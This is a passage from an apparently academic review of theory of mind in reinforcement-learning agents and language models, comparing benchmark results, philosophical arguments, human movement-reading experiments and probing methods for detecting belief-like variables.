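| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 70B predicted nearly every move its partner made but still played hardly better than chance. Spreading one's moves evenly is the standard game-theoretic solution because no opponent can exploit it, but it forgoes wins against a partner who only plays rock. Even when the prompt stated the partner's actual next move, Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24, which fell to 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising points.

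The DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason before answering, showed the opposite pattern: it played slightly better than the table learner but predicted its partner much less accurately. Riemer and colleagues obtained the predictions by asking a separate question, so the model may still have estimated its partner's next move when choosing its own.

These models are now old, so their scores are dated, and Riemer and colleagues accept that training on the games themselves would easily remove the problem. The distinction is still in use, however. *DialToM* (2026), a test based on conversations, builds on it, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects it with a "knowing-doing gap" in language models. Training on task reward directly improves how agents act and never requires them to report a prediction, so for these agents the gap is less likely to take the form seen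 in Llama 2.

### Why the method is not supposed to matter

The table learner illustrates the main argument. Reinforcement learning methods are model-based if they learn to predict what will happen and use those predictions to choose actions. Model-free methods learn directly which actions lead to reward in each situation. The table learner chooses actions from its table of values and makes predictions from a separate count of past moves, so it adapts to its partner without using a model of the partner.

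Riemer and colleagues argue that theory of mind should require an explicit model only if model-based methods could produce behaviour that model-free methods could not. In reinforcement learning, both kinds of method can produce the same behaviour. The sceptics relied on a similar equivalence when they replaced every inference with a rule that maps visible behaviour to a response. They concluded that behaviour can't establish that an agent infers goals, whereas Riemer and colleagues conclude that it doesn't have to. The latter see no practical difference between predicting a partner from its real reasons and predicting it from something perfectly correlated with those reasons.

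### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had defended a related position decades earlier. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting what something will do. Someone using it treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. He argues that if this strategy yields many reliable predictions about something, that thing really has beliefs, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, Dennett, 1988).

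This sounds far too generous. Dennett points out that a lectern could count as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excludes it because attributing this belief and desire to it doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew the lectern would stay put, and we chose its beliefs to fit.

With people, the attribution does add something. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body, and so predict exactly how he will dial the phone to order 500 shares. Their predictions are all correct, but if they don't see that he is placing an order, they miss a real pattern, which is that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market.

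A trained agent in the workshop might go left when its partner walks right, when the partner detours around a table to get there, and when the partner starts on the right but turns back for a tool. Saying that the agent thinks its partner wants the right-hand station would cover all these cases and predict new ones. But if the agent always takes the station farther from its partner, that rule predicts its behaviour better, including its mistakes, and attributing thoughts to the agent adds as little as attributing them to the lectern. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a condition for attributing goals, which is that doing so must bring together behaviours that a mechanistic explanation would leave separate.

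### Acting on what others know

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests functional theory of mind in a simulated house. Language models control two to four agents. Each agent is barred from some rooms, knows things the others don't, and can send only a few messages. The 300 tasks involve jobs such as putting an object on the right cabinet or leaving a fridge open. An agent has to work out who needs which fact and pass it on in time, so the tasks mostly test reasoning about what partners know. They do not separately test whether agents can infer goals from movement.

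The functional score depends only on the state of the house at the end. For the literal score, each agent then answers a question about what another agent knows. To rule out tasks that are too hard to carry out, Juneja and colleagues had agents attempt each task with all the private information revealed, and rejected any task the agents failed. They also made a harder set. An AI system wrote the tasks for both sets after seeing examples. Leading models had failed 80% of the examples used for the standard set and 90% of those used for the hard set.

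The table gives the average success rate of a single attempt on matched subsets of the two sets.

| Model | Standard: task completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: task completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
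| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

(The last three models, and Kimi-K2.5 among them, had some missing attempts, which count as failures.)

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three of its attempts. This stricter result adds little to the averages, because if all the tasks were equally difficult, a model with an 8% chance on each attempt would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 2,000.

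The failures are more informative. In one, only the first agent knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43. It spent 15 turns on other jobs before telling anyone, and by then a second agent had guessed cabinet 40 and a third had put the frame there. Of 40 failures the researchers examined by hand, 37 involved a similar breakdown in coordination, such as an agent withholding a fact or asking a partner to work in a room the partner could not enter.

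The hard set exaggerates the gap between answering questions correctly and completing tasks, because its examples were chosen from tasks that models had failed to complete, whether or not they could answer the questions. On the standard set, both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly. Either score can therefore be higher than the other, which supports Riemer and colleagues' case for measuring them separately, but these results don't give a general estimate of the size of the gap.

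An agent can also complete a task without considering what its partners know. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed their check on the private information given to agents, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. They explain that the information had begun to include instructions for coordinating, which the agents could just follow.

### Policies that agree until the next test

The argument that model-free and model-based methods can express the same behaviour is correct, but a method may not learn every behaviour it can express. For example, AssistanceZero's trained policy can choose helpful actions directly from the history of the game. PPO trains a network to do the same, but that network learned to help very little.

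Agents with the same perfect score may have learned different things. Suppose one player of rock, paper, scissors always chooses whatever beats the partner's last move, and another learns how the partner's moves depend on its own and then plays the best reply. Against a partner that repeats one move, both soon win every round. If the partner switches to playing whatever beats the player's last move, the second player can learn this and keep winning. The first will either tie every round or alternate between winning and losing, depending on how the game began. Either way, its regret averages 1 per round, the same as for random play.

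Riemer and colleagues tested this second kind of partner. The DeepSeek model's regret rose from 0.07 to 0.91, while the table learner's rose from 0.08 to 0.22. The model's scores are close to what the last-move rule would produce, although nobody checked whether it was following that rule.

A functionalist, who defines a mental ability by what it does, can count this as a success, because a second test showed a difference that the first had not, and nobody had to look inside the model. On this view, the remedy for a misleading score is a wider range of tests. Riemer and colleagues call for tests with partners who have different personalities, in different social settings.

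Dennett gives a reason to think that varied tests also reveal something about how a system works internally. A thermostat's control mechanism could also regulate a water tank, so hardly anything about it concerns temperature. If it could also see people shivering, buy its own fuel and check the windows for draughts, its internal states would have many more functions, and it would no longer work if connected to a tank. The same reasoning applies to an agent that reads its partner's movements. In the corridor, a stored list of 1,024 responses would cover every ten-step walk. With four directions and 20 places that might each have a wall, the list would need about 1.1 trillion entries. An agent that handled all of these cases after ordinary training would have to do some calculation.

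This argument rules out a list, but it doesn't establish that the calculation is an inference about goals, because another compact rule might fit every test so far. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) warns that judging systems only by their behaviour could commit researchers to cataloguing everything theory of mind makes possible, and that no evaluation will cover it all. Researchers also have to decide which tests to add. The partner that counters the player's last move is a good test because it separates a specific rule from a more flexible strategy. An experimenter who had never thought of that rule might instead have added 50 more partners who always repeat themselves.

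A functionalist could define the ability to infer goals by successful adaptation and still use evidence from inside networks to predict how an agent will adapt to partners it hasn't been tested with. That position seems sensible, and it removes most of the practical disagreement with those who want to know the mechanism.

A philosophical problem remains. Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, even if two systems would behave identically in every possible situation. An agent that uses the list of 1,024 responses and an agent that calculates a posterior would behave identically if they only had to respond to ten-step walks in that corridor. On Block's view, one could be inferring its partner's goal while the other was not. Riemer and colleagues would give both the same functional score, and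 no further test in the corridor could show that either view was wrong.

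## How people read a coworker's goal from movement, and how agents compare

Block's point about systems that behave alike applies to people too. A worker who turns left when a colleague drifts right might be inferring a goal or following a habit. The four views of trained agents involve different assumptions about how this worker decides. Designers who build in inverse planning usually assume people do roughly the same, while Aru and colleagues stress how often people fall back on shortcuts. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly by showing people short clips of someone moving and asking what that person is trying to do.

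### Watching a dot cross a maze

Baker and colleagues compared inverse planning with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 16 people watched a dot move through a grid 17 squares wide and nine high, with a wall in it. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. When the animation paused partway, participants picked the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it. The dot left a trail, so they didn't have to remember its path.

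The team compared the average ratings with four models. Three are versions of inverse planning. The dot has one fixed goal in the first, may change its goal after any move in the second, and may visit one subgoal on the way in the third. The fourth model is the last-move rule.

If goals can change, older moves still count, but less than recent ones. Suppose the partner in the corridor has a one in four chance of choosing a goal afresh after each move, the rate that best fitted people's ratings in this experiment. After three steps right and one left, the probability that the right-hand station is the goal is then 0.59, compared with 0.88 if the goal is fixed and 0.27 under the last-move rule.

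In the second experiment, people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the dot was heading for at an earlier, marked point. In the third, 23 people watched the same dot make up to four journeys to a single visible goal. They then judged whether, from a new starting place, it would go straight to the goal or pass through a spot that it might have been visiting on purpose. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

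| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the last-move rule did almost as well as the best model because the two agree on most paths. The trials where they differed used the wall with a gap. After the dot went round the wall, its latest move pointed equally towards goals A and B, so the last-move rule rated them equally likely. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, the goal just beyond the gap. When the next move led clearly towards B, people switched to B, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

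The third experiment poses a stronger challenge to the last-move rule. People expected the indirect route if the dot had passed through the same spot from several starting points, and they were more confident the farther the dot had gone out of its way. If a wall explained the bend in the path, they expected the direct route. The last-move rule can't use earlier paths to predict a route from a new starting point, so Baker and colleagues had to extend it before it could make any prediction here.

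These results are good evidence that people compare a whole path with the routes that were available, but weaker evidence for any particular version of inverse planning. The version with changing goals fitted best in two experiments, and the version with subgoals fitted best in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose whichever kind of goal suits what they have seen, which is plausible but adds a step to the theory. The models also had to fit only the group's average, which can look Bayesian even if individuals follow cruder rules.

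Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, describe a 2017 extension of this work in which the observed agent sees only part of its surroundings and the observer infers its beliefs as well as its desires. They object that such models assume people observe and calculate probabilities exactly, although people have limited memories and often make less than ideal decisions.

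### What a reach gives away

Someone watching a coworker can see how they use their hands as well as where they move, whereas a dot in a maze shows only its path. A person may grasp a bottle differently to pour from it than to drink from it, which would give an observer a clue to their goal well before the bottle moves.

Some theorists doubted that this clue exists. Jacob and Jeannerod imagined a surgeon, Dr Jekyll, who is also the sadist Mr Hyde and makes the same hand movements in both roles. Somebody watching him pick up a scalpel could see that he is grasping it but not why. Becchio, Manera and colleagues (2012) reply in *Grasping intentions* that people move differently for different purposes. They place their fingers differently on a bottle depending on whether they are going to pour from it, throw it or move it. They also open the hand less widely and close it more slowly when they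 are about to pass an object to somebody than when they are just moving it.

Observers can use these differences. In one experiment that Becchio and colleagues review, people watched grasps by someone who was about to cooperate with a partner, compete with an opponent or act alone. The clips stopped when the fingers touched the object. Observers named the right intention 76% of the time from ordinary video and 72% when they saw only points of light marking the moving joints.

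Some people's movements are much easier to read than others'. In *Doing It Your Way*, Koul, Cavallo and colleagues (2016) recorded 17 people grasping a bottle to pour from it, drink from it or put it in a box, and used a statistical method to sort the recordings by style. Each person used the same style for a given purpose in all but four of the 461 recordings. They then showed 18 observers the most typical pouring and drinking grasps. The observers did not reliably do better than chance on one of the three pouring styles and two of the three drinking styles, which together made up about half of the clips. A second group, asked to tell pouring from placing, also failed to recognise the same pouring style reliably.

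*Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius, 2021) used a scene closer to daily life, the view across a dinner table. Four actors, wearing hats that hid their eyes, reached for one of four cups, either to drink from it or to move it. Observers judged which from clips that ended before the cup left the table, and nobody judged the same clip twice. The first experiment gave a barely positive result, with a median of 50.8% correct, where guessing gives 50%. The team then preregistered a larger experiment, fixing the hypothesis and analysis in advance. Its observers averaged 46.9% correct. The data were about 25 times more likely if people perform at chance than if they do better.

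That average is about three standard errors below 50%, which is odd. The planned test was only for scores above chance. The low score may be an accident, or the observers may have noticed a real difference between the two kinds of grasp and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure how much the movements in their clips differed, so there may have been few differences for observers to detect. They point to an earlier experiment in which observers failed with a random selection of grasps and succeeded only with the most typical ones. Together with the results on style, this suggests that people can read intention from a clear grasp, but that many everyday grasps are not clear. A coworker's hand movements are therefore a less reliable guide to their goal than the 76% figure suggests. In ordinary settings, people also see whether a cup is full or empty. Alhasan,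 Karin and colleagues, in *Kinematics in context*, criticise research on movement alone for leaving out such cues. They had people watch a reach in a setting that suggested one purpose or left it open, then describe the actor's intention in their own words.

*Kinematic priming of action predictions* (Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people read intentions from a grasp without being asked to. Twenty people watched a hand reach for a bottle, then saw a photograph of someone drinking or pouring and had to say which it was. The photograph was unambiguous, so they could have ignored the reach, but they answered faster when the reach and the photograph shared a purpose. Their first glance, about 200 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, also tended to land where the action that matched the reach would be.

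An hour later, the same people judged the purpose of each reach directly. Scaliti and colleagues described each reach with 64 measurements. They used these to fit a statistical model that predicted the true purpose and a separate one for each observer that predicted that person's answers. The first model predicted the purpose perfectly. People used most of the information in the measurements but not all of it, and relied mainly on the wrist's height and sideways path. The effect on their response times depended on how much information they personally read from a reach rather than how much it contained.

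The model that predicts people's answers so well is a weighted sum of a few measurements, so a sceptic about trained agents would say that these observers had only learned a behavioural regularity. Scaliti and colleagues argue that the faster responses show more than a learned regularity, because the reach and the photograph share nothing relevant except the actor's intention. But after years of watching people pour, the observers could also have learned to associate one kind of reach with the sight of pouring, without any idea of intention. Povinelli and Vonk's argument about chimpanzees therefore applies to these adults too, at least for this quick kind of reading.

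One account of how people read a grasp is that the observer's own motor system rehearses the movement, much as an agent using the Self Other-Modeling method runs its own policy from its partner's position. Rutkowska and colleagues tested for this rehearsal by recording a muscle that opens the mouth. They found no more activity before observers saw drinking than before they saw placing. But the muscle did not respond clearly even while observers watched the drinking itself, so the measurement may have been too insensitive to show whether rehearsal occurred.

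### Moving so that a partner can tell

In most of these experiments, the person on the screen had no reason to make their goal clear. Coworkers often do, and they can change how they move to make it obvious. Becchio and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sent words to a partner by lifting coloured balls in a certain order. They reached for the balls more carefully than when they had nothing to communicate.

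*Identifying others' informative intentions from movement kinematics* (2018) tested whether observers can tell what a person wants to convey from how they move. Earlier work had shown that people move differently depending on what they want to convey. The experimenters showed an actor playing a virtual xylophone as moving points of light, and exaggerated the features that carry this information. Observers used both the timing and the shape of the movements to tell plain playing from playing meant to inform somebody, and to tell different informative purposes apart. Because the experimenters had amplified the cues, natural movements may be harder to read.

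Inverse planning is more complicated when people move in ways meant to signal their goals. Suppose two workstations stand side by side at the far end of a room, and a colleague heading for the right-hand one swings wide to the right. Her path is longer than necessary, and the basic formula treats wasted steps as mistakes. An observer who knows she wants to be understood would instead take the detour as a deliberate signal that she is going to the right-hand workstation.

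Working together also differs from watching, because each person's movements affect the other's. In another experiment that Becchio and colleagues describe, participants either built a tower with a partner or competed with her to place a block first. The partner was an actor who sometimes behaved competitively in the cooperative task, or cooperatively in the competitive one. In those trials, the participants' reaches shifted towards the pattern that suited her behavior rather than their instructions. The participants may have inferred what she intended and planned a new movement. Becchio and colleagues also allow that they may have matched how she moved, which requires no inference about her goal.

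### A fast system and a slower one

The quick glances in Scaliti and colleagues' experiment came at about 200 milliseconds, while deliberate judgements about the same reaches took more than 600. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) develops a 2009 proposal that could explain such differences. It suggests that adults have an efficient but inflexible way of tracking other minds, and a more demanding one that can fully handle beliefs and intentions.

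Their main evidence is about what others see and believe. Adults take longer to say how many objects they can see if a bystander sees a different number, even though the bystander is irrelevant to the task. This suggests that they track the bystander's view automatically. Yet adults are also slower to answer an unexpected question about what someone believes than a matching question about the facts, as if they hadn't worked out the belief until asked. Reasoning about beliefs also uses attention and working memory. These findings conflict if people have only one way of tracking what others see and believe, but not if they have two.

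Butterfill and Apperly then describe the minimum that the fast system could need. It treats a goal as an outcome that a set of movements occurs to bring about, which roughly means that the movements occur because movements of that type have brought about that outcome before. The observer doesn't have to think of the goal as something in the other person's head. The system uses "registration" in place of belief. Registration is a relation between a person, an object and the place where that person last came across it. The system predicts that people will act as if an object were in that place.

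Registration would be enough to explain how the chimpanzees behaved in Hare and colleagues' 2001 experiments. A subordinate that tracked where the dominant last encountered the fruit could expect the dominant to search there even after the fruit was secretly moved. Registration goes further than Povinelli and Vonk's rule about who was present, because a single record affects the prediction of any action involving the object. It still falls short of belief, since it involves no idea of how things seem to the other animal.

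The fast system should therefore make wrong predictions when someone mistakes one object for two. Suppose a toolbox is red on one side and blue on the other, and a colleague who has seen each side separately thinks there are two toolboxes. She knows the red one is on the bench and is still searching for the blue one. A system that stores only "colleague, toolbox, bench" would predict that she goes to the bench, because it cannot record that she believes there are two toolboxes. Butterfill and Apperly propose tests of this kind, with a puppet that looks like a different person from each side, to find out which system an infant uses.

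This account describes what someone could represent, without claiming to have shown that infants or chimpanzees represent it. It matters for trained agents because it lowers the standard for matching what people do. An agent that linked a partner's movements to the outcomes they usually produce, and used that link across many situations, would match the fast system's grasp of goals, but not the reasoning of a person who works out that a colleague is walking past the workstation to reach a fire extinguisher.

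### Judging ability and effort

What a movement reveals about a goal depends on how capable the mover is, and people allow for this. Between Baker and colleagues' first and second maze experiments, the β that best fitted people's ratings fell from 2 to 0.5, which means people treated the dot as less reliable in the second. Participants in the second experiment were newly told that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". Baker and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the drop, along with the greater difficulty of judging a goal in retrospect.

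Babies appear to make a similar allowance, as *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) reports in its summary of the research. If a shape has always taken a sensible route round an obstacle, infants expect it to go straight to its goal once the obstacle has gone, but they form no expectation about its route if it took needless detours from the start. When someone goes farther or works harder for an object, infants can also infer that the person values it more.

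Judgements like these link ability to goals. A colleague who struggles across a cluttered room to the right-hand station probably has a strong reason to be there, while one who takes the nearest seat may not care which she gets. The Overcooked agents that learned how fast their partners worked had something comparable to the judgement of ability, but their task never required them to use it to work out what a partner wanted.

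### People and machines on the same task

Nguyen and Gonzalez had people and a program observe agents trained by reinforcement learning, and compared the two. Each agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid containing four coloured objects, one of which was worth far more to it than the others. The 198 human participants watched 20 episodes. In each, they saw half of the agent's path, guessed its next step and goal, and then saw the rest. Afterwards they predicted the agent's first step and final object in six new grids.

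The program is a model of human memory. It stores experiences, recalls recent and frequent ones most easily, and chooses by averaging the outcomes it recalls. It doesn't use Bayes' rule to infer a goal. When it was given whole paths, it learned an agent's preference from which objects the agent had taken before. It named the final object correctly 60% of the time when the valuable object was about as close as the nearest alternative, and 35% of the time when it was at least four steps farther away. Guessing would give 25%. In the harder grids, the agents themselves often took a closer object instead. People also did worse in those grids, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the program's on either question at any level of difficulty.

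The match is limited evidence about reading movement, because the test asked for a prediction before the agent had taken a step in the new grid. The answer had to come from knowing the agent's preferences, and remembering what it usually took would be enough. The program had also learned from 500 episodes and people from only 20, although people saw the whole grid. Participants' accuracy had no significant correlation with their scores on theory-of-mind questionnaires, which covered false beliefs, taking another's perspective and reasoning about what people think others think.

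The Baby Intuitions Benchmark compares machines with infants. An observer first watches eight short videos in which a simple shape behaves consistently, for example by always going to the same one of two objects. It then sees two endings, one of which doesn't fit the shape's goal. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. For machines, Gandhi and colleagues measured the prediction error on each ending and counted a response as correct if the error was larger for the implausible one, so guessing would score 50%.

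Two of the three neural networks tested were trained to imitate the shape's moves, and the third was trained to predict the next video frame. The designs drew on the character network in Rabinowitz and colleagues' observer.

| Test | What an observer who understands goals expects | Networks' scores |
|---|---|---|
| The two objects swap places | The shape follows its preferred object | 26–48% |
| A new shape appears | The newcomer need not share the preference | 48–50% |
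| An obstacle moves or disappears | The shape takes the new shortest route | 93–99% |
| The shape has wasted steps before | It may waste steps again | 50–74% |
| A barrier sometimes blocks the object | The shape fetches the key only when it needs it | 47–63% |

The networks with memory mostly predicted that the shape would go to the nearer object, whatever it had preferred before. This rule explains much of the pattern, because it doesn't help predict preferences but can be followed without making predictions of an efficient route worse. The network that scored 26% had wrongly learned that the shape preferred a place rather than an object. Infants of five and nine months correctly distinguish the two in the classic version of this test, in which a hand repeatedly reaches for one of two toys.

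The benchmark provides about 28,000 training episodes, each with several videos. Gandhi and colleagues think infants probably need only the eight videos in each test, but infants already have months of experience with people and objects. In 2021 they had no infant results for these videos and relied on earlier experiments, many of which used real hands or puppets. The networks were small, and their scores don't show what current systems can do.

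Gandhi and colleagues trained none of the networks with standard reinforcement learning because it needs an environment to act in and a reward to collect, and their benchmark supplies only recordings. A version of reinforcement learning that used recorded moves, with a reward for getting closer to the goal, did about as well as plain imitation. The low scores are therefore evidence against learning about goals from narrow recordings, but we can't conclude much from them about an agent that has had to coordinate with a partner.

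### Which comparisons are fair

The studies of people and the studies of agents differ on nearly every point that affects how easy it is to infer a goal.

| | People | Agents trained on task reward |
|---|---|---|
| What they observe | Bodies, faces and surroundings; in the mazes, a dot with its whole path drawn behind it | Often only positions on a grid, with or without memory |
| Prior knowledge | Years of dealing with others; in the mazes, also a marked list of goals | Whatever training partners have done |
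| Movement needed | About a second of reaching, if the grasp is a clear one | Unclear, though probes for a partner's destination or speed improve over an episode |
| Use of context | A gap in a wall, a full cup | Features of the training layouts that affected reward |
| Deliberate signals | Coworkers produce and read them | Possible if both agents gain from them, but perhaps meaningless to outsiders |
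| Asking | Normal at work, impossible in these experiments | Only if the designer provides a way to send messages |

The Tartu team's agents saw a single snapshot, while people saw a dot's entire path, so comparing the two is unfair. Comparing an agent that knows one kitchen thoroughly with people who have watched a stranger for a few seconds is just as misleading. A fair comparison would give both the same view, similar practice and the same task, which should include acting alongside the partner. Most of the people in these experiments only watched and gave ratings.

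People are at a disadvantage when they can't ask a coworker's goal. In the workshop with the pillar, a truthful answer to "which one are you taking?" before the partner moves would raise the expected reward from 1 point to 2. After one step, the answer would add 0.54 points, and after three steps, 0.36. A sensible worker would ask early, if asking takes little effort, and rely on movement once the answer is nearly obvious. Experiments that rule out questions therefore test people on inferring goals from movement, which they can often do without.

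The gap in the wall would be a good test for both agents and people. An experimenter could train agents on task reward in rooms without gaps, then add a gap and have a partner walk past it. If the agents immediately treated the station behind the wall as less likely, as people did in the mazes, it would be much harder to argue that they only follow rules about position. The experiment could also change the human standard that agents are compared against. People who had to choose a station within half a second, with no trail on the screen, might ignore the gap and go by the partner's last step. An agent that did the same would then match how people coordinate in a hurry, though not their considered judgements.

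## How to tell a belief-like variable from a behavioural regularity

If an agent passed the test with the gap in the wall, a rule about position would no longer explain its behaviour, but researchers would still not know what inside the agent produced it. If the agent is artificial, they can investigate this by recording and altering its activations. Aru and colleagues urge researchers to find the units that model other agents and manipulate them to test whether they are necessary or sufficient for the behaviour.

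Five findings would support the claim that an agent has a belief-like variable for its partner's goal. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

- The goal is easier to read from the activations than from the input.
- The reading follows the evidence as a posterior would.
- One variable links many cues to many responses.
- Changing the variable changes behaviour as predicted.
- The variable can be wrong, and the agent then errs accordingly.

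The choice of task matters as much as the choice of measurement. In the open corridor, the step count equals the log-odds, so an agent that only counted steps could produce all of these findings except the link between many cues and many responses.

### Reading a goal from activations

To train a linear probe, an experimenter runs the finished agent for many episodes without changing its weights. At each time step, the experimenter records the agent's activations, a list of perhaps 128 numbers called h, together with the goal that the partner turned out to have. The probe has its own list of 128 weights, w_k, for each possible goal k, and it gives that goal a score:

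score for goal k = w_k · h

The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the softmax of these scores gives high probabilities to the partners' true goals. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on episodes left out of training.

A second probe, trained on the agent's input, provides the comparison. If it does worse than the first, as it did for the Tartu team's agents, the network has made the information more accessible. For an agent with memory, the fair comparison is with the whole history of its observations, because a probe on a memory that merely stored the last ten observations would predict anything that depends on the past better than a probe on the current observation alone.

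Poor probe accuracy doesn't prove that the information is missing from the activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through a grid towards a goal square. They found that the model encoded a rough map of the grid non-linearly, which a linear probe can miss. The risk with a more flexible probe is that it may compute the answer itself from whatever the activations contain.

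In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure this risk. They studied probes that read grammatical facts, such as parts of speech, from language models. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, kept that label the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so accuracy on the control shows how much the probe can memorise. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A probe that scores 80% on the real task and 75% on the control is less convincing than one that scores 70% and 40%.

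An experimenter could do the same with partners by giving each one an arbitrary "goal" that never changes. This would help check the Overcooked probes, which Mon-Williams and colleagues tested on partners whose speeds had already appeared in the training data. If the probes could learn the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the speeds, they might only have been identifying individual partners.

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe reads. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, make this point to explain why they altered activations as well as reading them. In the workshop where only the agent can operate the left-hand station, for example, the agent goes left whatever its partner's goal is, but a probe might still read that goal accurately from a leftover trace of the partner's steps.

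### Following the evidence

Inverse planning specifies how much each step should change the reading. In the open corridor, each step should change the log-odds by 1 if β is 0.5, but by only 0.2 if the partner is erratic and β is 0.1. For the partner who takes the left-hand station on nine days out of ten, the log-odds on the right-hand goal should start at −2.2 instead of 0. Requiring the agent's readings to match all these numbers is a much stricter test than requiring them to become more accurate during an episode.

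The probe alone can make its output match Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent's memory holds only the net step count. A probe trained to predict the partner's goal will learn to multiply this count by the number that predicts the goal best, which is 1 when β is 0.5 and 0.2 when β is 0.1. It will also learn to add a constant that reflects how often partners go each way. Its output will then follow Bayes' rule closely, even though the agent has only counted steps.

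An experimenter could train the probe on episodes with reliable partners, then keep its weights fixed and test it while the agent works with a partner whose earlier trips have shown it to be erratic. If the probe's output changes by only 0.2 per step, instead of the 1 per step seen with reliable partners, the agent's memory must already give less weight to each step. If the output still changes by 1, the probe is tracking a count of steps.

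Finding a count in memory wouldn't quite settle whether the agent has a belief-like variable, because the agent might store the count and the partner's reliability separately and multiply them only when it chooses an action. The experimenter would then have to look for the product in the layers between the memory and the action. Even if the experimenter finds an accurate running estimate, it may have no effect on what the agent does.

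### One variable between many cues and many responses

The psychologist Andrew Whiten made a different kind of argument in the debate about whether apes read minds, based on how many connections an animal needs between what it sees and what it does.

Suppose a partner can reveal that it will take the right-hand station by walking towards it, turning to face it, picking up a tool that is useful only there, or putting on the gloves that the job requires. The agent can usefully respond by going to the left-hand station, keeping out of the right-hand aisle, fetching parts for its own job, or leaving the partner's parts on the right-hand bench. An agent that connected each of the four cues directly to each of the four responses would need 4 × 4 = 16 links. If every cue instead fed into one variable, "the partner is going right", and every response depended on that variable, the agent would need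 only 4 + 4 = 8 links.

The advantage of a shared variable grows with the number of cues and responses. Ten of each require 100 separate rules but only 20 links. A new cue also requires less learning. In the workshop, a fifth cue would require four new rules but only one new link. To test which the agent has, an experimenter could train it to expect its partner on the right when a green lamp comes on, in a version of the room where it can only go left, and then restore the other three responses. If the lamp is connected to a variable that already controls those responses, the agent should immediately start leaving parts on the right-hand bench when it sees the lamp. If it has separate rules, it will have to learn each response to the lamp from reward.

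Probes can test the same idea on the agent's internal state. An experimenter could train a probe only on episodes in which the partner walks to the station, then apply it to episodes in which the partner stands still and picks up the tool. If both cues change the same variable, the probe should decode the right-hand goal in both cases.

Whiten's argument gives little reason to expect a variable in simple tasks. With two cues and two responses, direct rules and a variable both need four connections. With one cue and one response, a direct rule needs one connection and a variable needs two. An agent that sees only positions and chooses only where to go is close to these simple cases. The argument also depends on fewer connections being easier to learn, which is plausible for a network but not guaranteed, because reinforcement learning rewards good actions regardless of how many connections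 produce them.

The variable might instead represent the agent's own plan. All four cues could lead the agent to plan to go left, and that plan would produce several of the responses. To separate the two, the experimenter needs a situation in which the same partner goal calls for a different plan. For example, if the left-hand station is out of order, an agent whose partner is going right should take the job in the middle of the room. A variable for the partner's goal should then keep the same value as before, while a variable for the agent's plan should change.

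Povinelli and Vonk could accept such a variable and say that it stands for a category of behaviour. That reply would matter a good deal for beliefs but less for goals, because walking right, picking up a particular tool and putting on gloves have no visible feature in common. They belong to one category only because they lead to the same outcome.

### Changing the variable

An experimenter has to change a variable to find out whether an agent uses it. The model for such a study is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, in which Bush and colleagues examined an agent that had learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from reward. The agent plays alone, so the study concerns its own plans.

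The agent's network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it, or that the agent would never enter it again. Other probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. With five possible answers and 32 activations, each probe had only 160 weights, which left little room for memorising. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others, where these probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board.

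The team then used the probes' weights to write plans into the network. To make the agent represent answer k for a square, they added the corresponding list of weights to that square's activations:

new activations = old activations + w_k

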